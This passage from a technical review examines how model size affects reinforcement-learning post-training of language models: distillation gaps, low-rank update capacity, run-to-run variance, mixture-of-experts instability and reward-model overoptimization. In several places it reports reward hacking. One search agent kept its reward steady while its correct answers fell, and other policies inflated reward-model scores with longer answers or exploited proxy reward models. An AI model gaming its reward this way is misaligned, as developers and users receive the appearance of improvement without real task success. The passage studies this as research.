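| 7 | 0.338 | 0.380 | 8 | 0.366 |
| 14 | 0.450 | 0.488 | 14 | 0.388 |
| 32 | 0.540 | 0.590 | 32 | 0.412 |

The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved about two and a half times as many problems as the smallest Qwen2.5 base model, with 0.5 billion, did after training. The difference in size is unlikely to explain much of this, because tripling the Qwen2.5 base model to 1.5 billion parameters raised its pass rate after training only from 0.070 to 0.116. The Qwen3 model therefore also beat the trained 1.5-billion-parameter base model, and it nearly matched the trained 3-billion-parameter one.

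Pretraining explains some of the advantage. Before any distillation, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 32.4% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 19.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Tan and colleagues' table therefore can't show how much distillation contributed, but it does show that a model of about this size can reach a pass rate far above 0.070.

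In the Qwen3 column, the 4-billion-parameter model oddly scores higher than the dense models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. A limit on answer length could have caused this. Qwen3 models reason at length by default, and Qwen allowed up to 32,768 tokens in most of its own tests, while Tan and colleagues used a limit of 4,096 in their experiments. If they also applied that limit to Qwen3, it would have cut off many answers. The small Qwen3 models' true advantage would then be larger than the table suggests, and the apparent win for reinforcement learning at 14 and 32 billion parameters would mean little.

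### The size gap after distillation

Distillation does not remove the gap between small and large models. If it did, the capacity view would have little support. The table below gives Qwen's own scores for its dense Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on. The five smaller models learned by distillation, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through several stages of SFT and reinforcement learning.

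| Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.7 | 77.6 | 27.9 |
| 1.7 | 48.3 | 93.4 | 40.1 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 97.0 | 55.9 |
| 8 | 76.0 | 97.4 | 62.0 |
| 14 | 79.3 | 96.8 | 64.0 |
| 32 | 81.4 | 97.2 | 68.4 |

On MATH-500, scores stop improving with size at about 4 billion parameters, partly because they are already close to the maximum. On AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model is within eight points of a model eight times its size, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model is far behind. The smallest model also does little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test. This is some of the strongest evidence for a capacity limit at the bottom of the range, since the smallest model had strong teachers and still learned comparatively little. But the training data may also have been a poor fit. Long solutions from a much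 larger model may contain steps that are too hard for a very small one to learn, and it might have learned more from simpler demonstrations.

DeepSeek's distilled models show a similar order. On AIME 2024, the Qwen-based students scored 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model later scored 73.8%, slightly more than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, so these scores aren't capacity limits either. The small gain from 14 to 32 billion is also hard to interpret, because a student that learns only by imitation usually levels off near its teacher's score, here 79.8%, whatever its size. Large students can therefore score closer together than they would under a better teacher.

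Reinforcement learning can add a lot after distillation. JustRL (He et al.) raised DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student to about 55% on AIME 2024, roughly what the 7-billion-parameter student scored without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would presumably have improved the larger student too.

*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* includes reinforcement learning results for two sizes of Qwen3. Average scores over eight contests rose from 8.9% to 25.2% in 500 steps for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 17.8% to 39.9% in 100 steps for the 4-billion-parameter model. The gap grew from 8.9 to 14.8 percentage points. The odds of success grew by similar factors, 3.4 for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger, but the smaller model needed five times as many steps. As in the travel-planning experiment, the larger model started ahead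 and stayed ahead by about the same odds ratio.

These two models illustrate how a model can hold a better policy than reinforcement learning finds for it. Their starting scores on AIME 2024, 11.9% and 24.8%, are close to the 13.4% and 25.0% that Qwen reports for its released models with long reasoning switched off. If they are the same models, reinforcement learning raised the smaller one to 35.6%, although its original weights could score 48.3% with long reasoning switched on, and raised the larger one to 55.0%, compared with 73.8% for its original weights with long reasoning. Qwen allowed 38,912 tokens per answer in the AIME tests with long reasoning, so part of the difference may come from the higher token limit.

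Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* discusses a more recent 3-billion-parameter model that has gone much further. It was trained with reinforcement learning and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. It scores 94.3% on AIME 2026 and 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, where several larger models in the same comparison exceed 80%. Mathematics contests require long reasoning from fairly few facts, whereas graduate science questions also require specialist knowledge. A small model has fewer weights in which to store that knowledge, so capacity could plausibly limit its score on GPQA Diamond. But 70.2% is slightly higher than the 68.4% that Qwen reported for its 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, so small models have improved on this test too. VibeThinker's developers did not test every training stage separately, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

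### How much room the update needs

A small model might also fall behind because its weights are already so full of what it learned in pretraining that they have little room for anything new. Researchers can test this by limiting how many parameters reinforcement learning can change.

LoRA does so by leaving each weight matrix W fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Only A and B change during training, and γ is a constant that sets the scale. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 1, A and B together have only 8,192.

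Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems, trying a range of learning rates for each method. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, LoRA at rank 1 reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included material that improves its mathematics, making it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. On a larger and harder set of problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model also learned almost identically at different LoRA ranks.

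The one-bit bound predicts this result. One of the Llama runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA for that model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier work found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. By the same arithmetic, one pass through Tan and colleagues' 50,000 problems would supply at most 1.6 million bits with 32 rollouts per problem, the largest group size they tested. Their smallest model has about 500 million parameters, so it is very unlikely that it scored low because it lacked room to store what it learned from reinforcement learning.

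This calculation counts information about the reward, not the computation that a model needs to solve a problem. Thinking Machines Lab also restricts it to methods like GRPO, since an algorithm that trained the model to predict its environment could learn far more from each attempt. Both of the models the lab trained with reinforcement learning had about 8 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show whether rank 1 works as well in smaller models.

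### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris and colleagues did compare sizes, using a method called TinyLoRA that can train even fewer numbers than rank-1 LoRA. It first splits each weight matrix into its strongest directions, written as U, S and V, and keeps them fixed. It then adds a change built from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

W′ = W + US(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many weight matrices can share them, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with GRPO on difficult mathematics problems, choosing the best learning rate for each update size. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks and the share of full fine-tuning's gain that each update achieved.

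| Model size (billions) | Trained parameters | Average score (%) | Share of full gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 32.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 37.1 | 29 |
| 3 | 252 | 45.0 | 80 |
| 3 | 504 | 46.1 | 88 |
| 3 | all | 48.0 | 100 |
| 7 | none | 40.3 | 0 |
| 7 | 13 | 50.1 | 66 |
| 7 | 196 | 53.2 | 87 |
| 7 | 392 | 54.4 | 95 |
| 7 | all | 55.2 | 100 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with 13 trained parameters than the 3-billion-parameter model did with all 3.1 billion trained. The larger model's advantage therefore cannot come from having more weights to train, and must come from the weights that training did not change.

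The smaller model needed a larger update to get most of its gain. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5 instruct models. Larger models reached 95% of their peak with fewer trained parameters, and on school mathematics the smallest updates improved only the larger models. They suggest that the weights already contain the knowledge needed for these problems and that training mostly changes the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. If so, a smaller model may need a larger update because it has to learn more than style. But 504 parameters are a tiny fraction of 3 billion, so the trend doesn't mean that the smaller model lacked capacity.

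Model family also mattered. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With about 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on school mathematics, while the Llama model of the same size reached 60%. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make a small update unusually effective.

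The percentages in the last column of the table are approximate because the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from a separate study. The paper's headline gain is also uncertain. The paper reports that training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91% on school mathematics, but its table lists the untrained score as 88.2%, which would make the gain only a few points. The contrast with SFT is clearer because both methods start from the same baseline. With 120 trained parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well, as one would expect if demonstrations contain far more information to absorb.

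Morris and colleagues also cite earlier findings that full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning makes small and relatively sparse changes, leaving many weights the same. Sparse changes fit the idea that the update needs little room, but rounding can produce them too. Zhao and colleagues measured that AdamW changes each weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per update at a typical learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A weight near 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before the bfloat16 format stores a different number, which takes around 300 updates in the same direction. A saved model can therefore look mostly unchanged even if the training program kept a more precise copy in which nearly every weight moved.

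### The capacity limit that remains possible

Of the kinds of capacity that might limit a small model, these results come closest to ruling out storage for the update, at least for mathematics with a success-or-failure reward. They also mean that a model's score at the end of a reinforcement learning run can't be assumed to be the best its weights can achieve. Distillation found better policies for the same models at 8 and 32 billion parameters, and results from the small Qwen3 models suggest that better policies likely exist at around half a billion too.

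A small model's best possible policy may still be worse than a large model's. Larger students stay ahead after distillation, especially on graduate-level science, and in the 13-parameter result, most of the 7-billion-parameter model's advantage came from weights that reinforcement learning never changed. Those weights reflect both the network's size and what it learned in pretraining. Separating the two effects would require training students of different sizes, with matched starting success rates, from the same teacher until they stopped improving. If the smaller students still levelled off lower, and simpler demonstrations didn't help them, the most likely explanation would be a limit set by the number of parameters.

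## Whether larger models vary less between runs

Wu and colleagues claim that larger travel-planning agents train more stably, based on how smooth single runs were. Testing whether a second run would reach the same score requires repeated runs at several model sizes. Few groups have done this. They nearly always used three runs per model, and their results conflict.

### Three seeds at two sizes

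The clearest support for the claim that larger models vary less between runs comes from competitive programming. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. They trained each model with three random seeds on each of three versions of the tests. At 32 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 percentage points after 6,000 steps. At 7 billion, it was about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

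Zheng and colleagues consider this consistent with smaller models being more sensitive to initialization. However, the two models differ in more than size. The smaller is a Qwen2.5 model that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, and the larger is CWM, which Meta built for research on code.

The larger model was also less steady on hard problems than its overall score suggests. In one set of three runs, 49.0% of its programs for the 123 hardest problems crashed or gave wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds. The share that ran out of time or memory had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. All the other outputs were either correct programs or unreadable ones. Since the shares add up to 100%, the combined share of correct and unreadable outputs must have had a standard deviation of at least 2.4 points.

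A second comparison also found less variation in the larger model, but the difference was small. In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics with GRPO, using three seeds for each, and averaged their scores over five benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 43.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the 7-billion-parameter model 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5. The models also differed in training history, because the larger one had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

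Answer length varied far more between runs than scores did. The standard deviation of length was about 12% of the average at both sizes (245 of 2,095 tokens for the smaller model and 1,076 of 9,256 for the larger). Runs with similar accuracy can therefore produce models that behave differently and cost different amounts to use.

### The widest range of sizes

Tan and colleagues repeated their runs three times at every size, and their results don't support the claim that larger models vary less between runs. The table gives the standard deviation between repeats for the Qwen2.5 base models and for Llama 3. The "yardstick" column is the standard error √(p(1 − p)/500) for a model with pass rate p on 500 problems, and the last column divides the standard deviation by this standard error.

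| Model (billions of parameters) | Pass rate (%) | Spread between runs (points) | Yardstick (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 8.7 | 0.91 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 14.2 | 1.29 | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 28.5 | 1.47 | 2.02 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 | 39.5 | 1.49 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 | 50.6 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 | 56.4 | 1.43 | 2.22 | 0.64 |
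| Llama 3, 1 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3, 3 | 11.6 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3, 8 | 25.0 | 2.57 | 1.94 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3, 70 | 45.0 | 4.22 | 2.22 | 1.90 |

In Qwen2.5, the spread grows with model size up to 14 billion parameters, drops at 32 billion and returns to its earlier level at 72 billion. In Llama 3, it grows more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. Tan and colleagues label these figures average standard deviations. The pass rates beside them are lower than the final scores they report elsewhere, so the figures may cover several points in training instead of only the end.

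The low spread of the 32-billion-parameter base model, 0.56 points, is probably due to chance. The instruct model of the same size had a spread of 1.27 points, close to those of the neighbouring sizes. If the base model's true spread were 1.43 points, as measured at 72 billion parameters, three runs would give a spread of 0.56 or less about one time in seven.

### Why weak models look steady

A model that solves 6% of the problems can't fall by more than 6 points. This floor effect leaves scores close to zero little room to vary. All the repeats also start from the same weights, so runs that barely improve can't end up with very different scores.

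Measurement noise is also smaller when scores are near the floor (yardstick column). This difference could make mid-scoring models appear to vary up to twice as much as the weakest ones, even if training were equally repeatable at every size.

Dividing by the yardstick removes the upward trend in Qwen2.5, where the ratio falls slightly from 0.78 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.64 at 72 billion. This weakly supports the idea that larger models vary less than expected from their scores. In Llama 3, the ratio rises from 0.73 to 1.90, so the floor effect can't explain the whole increase.

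The yardstick is only a rough guide because it includes noise from the choice of problems, and every run answers the same 500. The remaining noise comes from sampling the answers, and it depends on how the model's success rate varies across problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average is 50%, but sampling one answer per problem gives noise of √(0.09/500), or 1.3 points, instead of 2.2. If it always solved half the problems and never solved the rest, this noise would be zero.

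Most of the spread in the larger Qwen2.5 models, about 1.4 points, could come from testing. Tan and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so the same model could score differently each time it was tested. Their figures do not separate this noise from real differences between the trained models.

The 4.2-point spread for the largest Llama model is harder to dismiss as sampling noise, which cannot exceed 2.2 points on a fixed set of 500 problems. If the noise were that high and training added no variation, three runs would show a spread of 4.2 points or more only about 3% of the time. This suggests that training does add variation, but it isn't decisive, because the researchers report 18 such figures across the two model families and one of them could be this large by chance.

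Expressing the spread as a percentage of each model's own score also changes the comparison. The spread is then about 14% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.5% for the largest, whereas in points the smallest models vary less. Judging whether a 2-point improvement is real requires the spread in points.

### How little three runs can show

The usual test for a difference in spread compares two groups' variances, the squares of their standard deviations. With three normally distributed results in each group, one variance must be at least 39 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so one standard deviation must be at least 6.2 times the other. The standard deviations of the smallest and largest Llama models differ by a factor of 5.6, just short of this, and those of the Qwen2.5 base models differ by a factor of at most 2.7.

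With only three runs per model, measured standard deviations often differ widely by chance. If two models have the same true standard deviation, the measured values will differ at least twofold 40% of the time and at least threefold 20% of the time. If one model's true standard deviation is twice the other's, a statistical test will detect the difference only about 10% of the time.

The programming experiment does somewhat better because it has three sets of runs at each size, and pooling them lowers the required ratio from 6.2 to about 2.4. Based on the published figures, the actual ratio is between 1.7 and 3.2, so the result is borderline. Pooling also assumes that the three sets are independent, although all start from the same model at each size.

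Detecting a twofold difference in spread with 80% probability would take about 18 runs of each model. Zheng and colleagues report that each of their runs took about 600 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and 11,000 at 32 billion, so 18 runs of the larger model would need around 200,000 GPU-hours. This demand for compute helps explain why the sizes that people most often claim are stable have the fewest repeat runs.

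### Runs needed to defend a small gain

The spread also determines how many runs it takes to show that one training recipe beats another. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, uses a standard formula:

n ≈ 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs per recipe, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the true difference in average score. Setting z_α = 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of detecting a difference when there is none, and setting z_β = 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ.

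Verma measured a seed-to-seed spread of about 5 points. With that spread, supporting a claim of a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of spread to gain, so halving the gain quadruples the runs. Verma concludes that most small gains in the literature, which are usually based on one to three seeds, would not pass this test.

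With the spreads that Tan and colleagues measured, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 8 runs per recipe for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 70 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These estimates are rough because each spread comes from three runs. The formula also assumes the spread is known, so it underestimates how many runs are needed when n is small. Still, two models of nearly equal size could need very different numbers of runs.

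The formula uses the spread between seeds, not the fluctuation within a run or evaluation noise. Developers can reduce this spread by testing each trained model more thoroughly, and sometimes by changing the training setup. In one of Verma's comparisons, runs in a compressed 4-bit number format had about a third of the spread of runs in bfloat16, which cut the number of runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about seven at the same model size.

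Fitted performance ceilings also vary between runs. Khatri and colleagues estimated an error margin of ±0.02 from three runs of ScaleRL. They don't report a separate margin for the larger Scout model, so these runs don't show whether ceilings vary less in larger models.

If the standard deviation between runs were 0.02, establishing a difference of 0.02 between two recipes' ceilings would take 16 runs of each recipe. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the comparison would use about 512,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 400,000 that Khatri and colleagues used for their whole study.

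### Differences between tasks and recipes

The variation between runs differs widely across experiments, even when the models are nearly the same size. Among 7-billion-parameter models, the spread was 0.5 points for Chen and colleagues' model, 0.7 to 1.0 for the coding model and about 1.5 for the Qwen2.5 base model. It was roughly 3.5 to 5 points for Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter travel-planning model.

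That is a seven- to tenfold range among models of almost the same size. Part of it comes from the tests, since an average over five benchmarks is less noisy than a score on one. Travel planning is also scored all-or-nothing, which magnifies small differences in how well a model follows each rule. Differences like these between unrelated studies would hide any effect of model size that wasn't large.

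In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to carry out machine-learning projects with tools for inspecting data and code. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters in total. They trained it with two recipes, running each with the same three seeds. One recipe rewarded only the final outcome. The other, SPICE, also scored each tool call by whether knowing a correct solution made that call more likely.

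| Recipe | Familiar kinds of task (%) | New data sources or targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 47.9 ± 1.0 | 43.0 ± 1.0 |
| SPICE | 68.7 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.0 |

All three SPICE runs beat all three outcome-only runs on both familiar and new tasks. The 20.8-point gap on familiar tasks is so large that three seeds are enough to confirm it. The 5-point gap on new tasks is also several times the spread between seeds, but Yu and colleagues measured it on only ten tasks, which each model attempted ten times, so more seeds would not show whether the gain extends to other tasks.

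The spreads here are as small as those of the much smaller models in mathematics and programming. However, all six runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, and the seeds changed only task order and rollout sampling. Repeating the SFT stage too might have shown more variation. Yu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model but did not repeat its runs, so they provide no comparison of spread between sizes.

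### How mixture-of-experts models can become unstable

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which have a source of instability that dense models lack. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a component called the router scores the experts, which are separate blocks of weights, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300, a tiny change can reverse their order and send the token through different weights.

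During reinforcement learning, a mixture-of-experts model can send the same token to different experts for two reasons. An update changes the router's scores slightly, so a token from an earlier rollout may now go to different experts than before. Rounding differences between the program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates can also change which experts are chosen, even with identical weights. Either can make a token's probability jump when the policy has hardly changed. Verma traced one such problem to AWQ, a method of compressing weights to speed up generation, which caused experts to switch in the middle of rollouts.

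GRPO is vulnerable to these jumps because it weights each token by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model generated it. GRPO's clipping does not contain every extreme ratio. For each token it uses the smaller of two values:

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

Suppose the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2 and a token's ratio jumps to 10. The formula uses the smaller of the unclipped and clipped values. If the advantage is +1, these are 10 and 1.2, so it uses 1.2. That value no longer depends on the current policy, so the token has no effect on the update. If the advantage is −1, the values are −10 and −1.2, so the formula uses −10, and the token counts ten times as much as it should. A few tokens like this in failed rollouts can dominate an update and move the policy far in the wrong direction.

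In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which uses one ratio for the whole answer. GSPO calculates this ratio by multiplying the ratios of all n tokens and taking the nth root, so a long answer doesn't automatically produce an extreme value. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 10 and all the others have a ratio of 1, the answer's ratio is 10^(1/1000), or about 1.002. One token that went to a different expert therefore barely affects the result. Verma credits GSPO with stopping the catastrophic collapse that token-level ratios cause in mixture-of-experts models.

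CISPO, the loss function in ScaleRL, instead caps each token's ratio whether the advantage is positive or negative, so the token in the example could not count ten times. Khatri and colleagues found CISPO marginally better than GSPO late in training, although they compared the two on a dense model. They also used ScaleRL to train Scout, which has 16 experts, for 7,100 steps and saw no sign of instability.

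Other fixes are harder to rank. Verma tested several stabilizers on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, separately and together. The combination had the best validation accuracy after 40 steps, but which setup did best depended on the metric.

Token-level ratios do not always cause problems. Yu and colleagues used them in all six of their runs, and the three runs of each recipe ended with very similar scores. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with ordinary GRPO, and its scores rose on all five benchmarks. But Yu's runs stopped after 100 updates and Chen's used a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷, so neither experiment shows what would happen in a long run with larger steps.

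Architecture and recipe can matter more than size. A dense 8-billion-parameter model became unstable under Khatri and colleagues' early recipe, while the much larger Scout trained steadily under the finished one. Comparing a small dense model with a large mixture-of-experts model would not separate the effect of size from that of routing.

### Smooth curves and rare collapses

A training curve can be steady even when a run is going badly. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's reward held at about 0.50 while its share of correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent had learned to earn the reward without finding the right answers. In another run, a 32-billion-parameter model had a loss of exactly zero on 70% of its training steps because every group of attempts on those steps either all succeeded or all failed. The flat loss reflected a lack of training signal rather than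 stability, and the model learned steadily from the remaining steps.

Standard deviation describes rare collapses badly. If nine runs score 60% and a tenth collapses to zero, the average is 54% and the standard deviation is 19 points, even though nine of the ten runs have the same score. The calculations above assume normally distributed scores, so they don't apply to results like these.

Three runs are also too few to rule out collapse. If a recipe fails 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that all three runs will succeed. Three successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5% would take 59 successful runs in a row. The small spreads in the programming and mathematics experiments therefore suggest that scores are repeatable when training works, but they provide little information about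 how often training fails at each size.

Zero variation between runs can mean that every run failed. When Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter travel planner with rewards only for success, all five runs collapsed to 0%. Their 32-billion-parameter model learned from the same rewards. This is better evidence than any of the standard deviations that larger models can be more stable, although the smaller model also avoided collapse when it received partial credit.

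## Whether larger models gain more when the reward is itself a learned model

Most of the experiments so far used a program to check each answer. No program can judge a short story or a piece of advice, so for such tasks developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, which then serves as the policy's reward. The usual training loss for one comparison is

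loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ turns the difference into a probability. A lead of 2, for example, corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer that answer. Because only differences matter, the score has no natural zero or maximum.

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes that the policy can exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. A larger policy might gain more from an imperfect reward because it is more capable, or gain less because it is better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

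### Two early studies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human comparisons by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy with PPO and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

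The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, following the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far training has moved the policy's output probabilities. The peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score but gained less before its peak. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy had diverged less from its starting point after the same number of updates, so it showed no sign of learning faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which measures how far a policy exploits the proxy, was almost the same for both. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter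 proxy.

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies used the same training settings, most of them defaults. The gold model was also no larger than the bigger policy, so its scores may not have reflected some of that policy's improvements.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of policy sizes, with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from both human preferences and labels for correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and programming. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. The gain also shrank as policy size increased with a 200-billion-parameter reward model. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling and suggest that errors in the reward model may cause it.

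### Points gained and errors removed

Both studies measured gains as differences in score. Tan and colleagues' results showed that model sizes can compare differently when gains are measured as proportional cuts in errors. The two measures can even rank model sizes in opposite orders. If training raises a small model's accuracy from 20% to 50% and a large one's from 80% to 95%, the small model gains more points (30 versus 15), but the large one cuts a larger share of its errors (75% versus 37.5%).

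| Measure | Small model (20% to 50%) | Large model (80% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 30 | 15 |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 37.5% | 75% |
| Factor by which the odds of success rise | 4.0 | 4.75 |

The small model gains twice as many points, but the large one removes twice the share of its errors. The large model could not have gained 30 points because it had only 20 left to gain. Points are the natural measure of how many more tasks a model will complete. The share of errors removed is more useful for comparing progress from different starting scores, but it assumes the remaining errors are equally hard to fix. If a benchmark has some wrong answer keys, the last few errors may be impossible to remove.

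The choice of measure probably does not explain all of Hou and colleagues' result. Their 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.3% on the three tests before RLHF, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9 points, which would remove the same share only if it had started at about 71%. They do not list its starting scores, but 71% would be more than twice the smaller policy's average.

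For Gao and colleagues, the share of errors removed is not even defined, because a gold score has no maximum.

### Two policies under seven reward models

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a kind of reward model that compares each answer with a reference answer, and tests two POLAR models against five conventional reward models. It uses each of the seven to train the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct models with PPO. Before this training, the two Qwen models averaged 54.95 and 64.49 on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the change in that average and the share of errors removed, taking 100 as the maximum score.

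| Reward model | 7 billion: points | 32 billion: points | 7 billion: errors removed (%) | 32 billion: errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | 3.9 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 5.4 | 4.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
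| POLAR-7B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 13.2 | 16.8 |

The larger policy gained fewer points with six of the seven reward models, as expected from the earlier studies. Most of the differences are small when measured by errors removed. With POLAR-1.8B, for instance, the smaller policy gained a third more points but removed only 5% more of its errors. With POLAR-7B, the policies tied on points and the larger one removed more errors. The paper gives one score per combination and no spread between runs, so differences of half a point could be due to chance.

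### Why a larger policy might gain less

The scores by task category support the idea that larger policies have less room to improve. On general reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter policy started 16 points ahead, and the 7-billion-parameter policy gained more under all seven reward models. On what the paper calls general tasks, the larger policy started only 4.6 points ahead, and the two policies' gains differed by at most 0.6 points under six reward models. Under the seventh, POLAR-7B, the larger policy gained 14.9 points and the smaller one 11.2. The smaller policy's greater average gain therefore came largely from general reasoning, where it had much more room to improve.

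Another possible cause is that the reward model cannot detect a strong policy's improvements and so does not reward them. The evidence is against a simple version of this explanation, in which the reward model has to be larger than the policy. Gains shrank even under Hou and colleagues' 200-billion-parameter reward model, which was as large as their largest policy. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy gained more than twice as much from POLAR-7B as from a conventional 72-billion-parameter reward model.

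The reward model's quality may matter more than its size. Replacing POLAR-1.8B with POLAR-7B added 1.9 points to the larger policy's gain and 0.6 to the smaller one's, as expected if stronger policies need a reward model that makes finer distinctions. But replacing Skywork-Reward-27B with the 72-billion-parameter model helped the smaller policy more, by 1.0 point against 0.5. Errors in the reward model also limit small policies. In one of Hou and colleagues' comparisons, a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised their 9-billion-parameter policy's average on five tests by 2.8 points, while a 9-billion-parameter one raised it by 1.6.

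*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the reward model can set the limit. It finds that performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how far the policy may diverge from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no improvement. The cap rises very slowly with more data: going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises it by only about 3%. The formula has no term for policy size, so it does not predict that larger policies gain less, but it does suggest that a more capable policy cannot make up for too few comparisons.

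*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that different starting policies improved most with different reward models. Training can still be slow with an accurate reward model if it gives a policy's answers nearly identical scores. Using the same reward model for every policy can therefore distort a comparison between sizes, much as using the same learning rate can.

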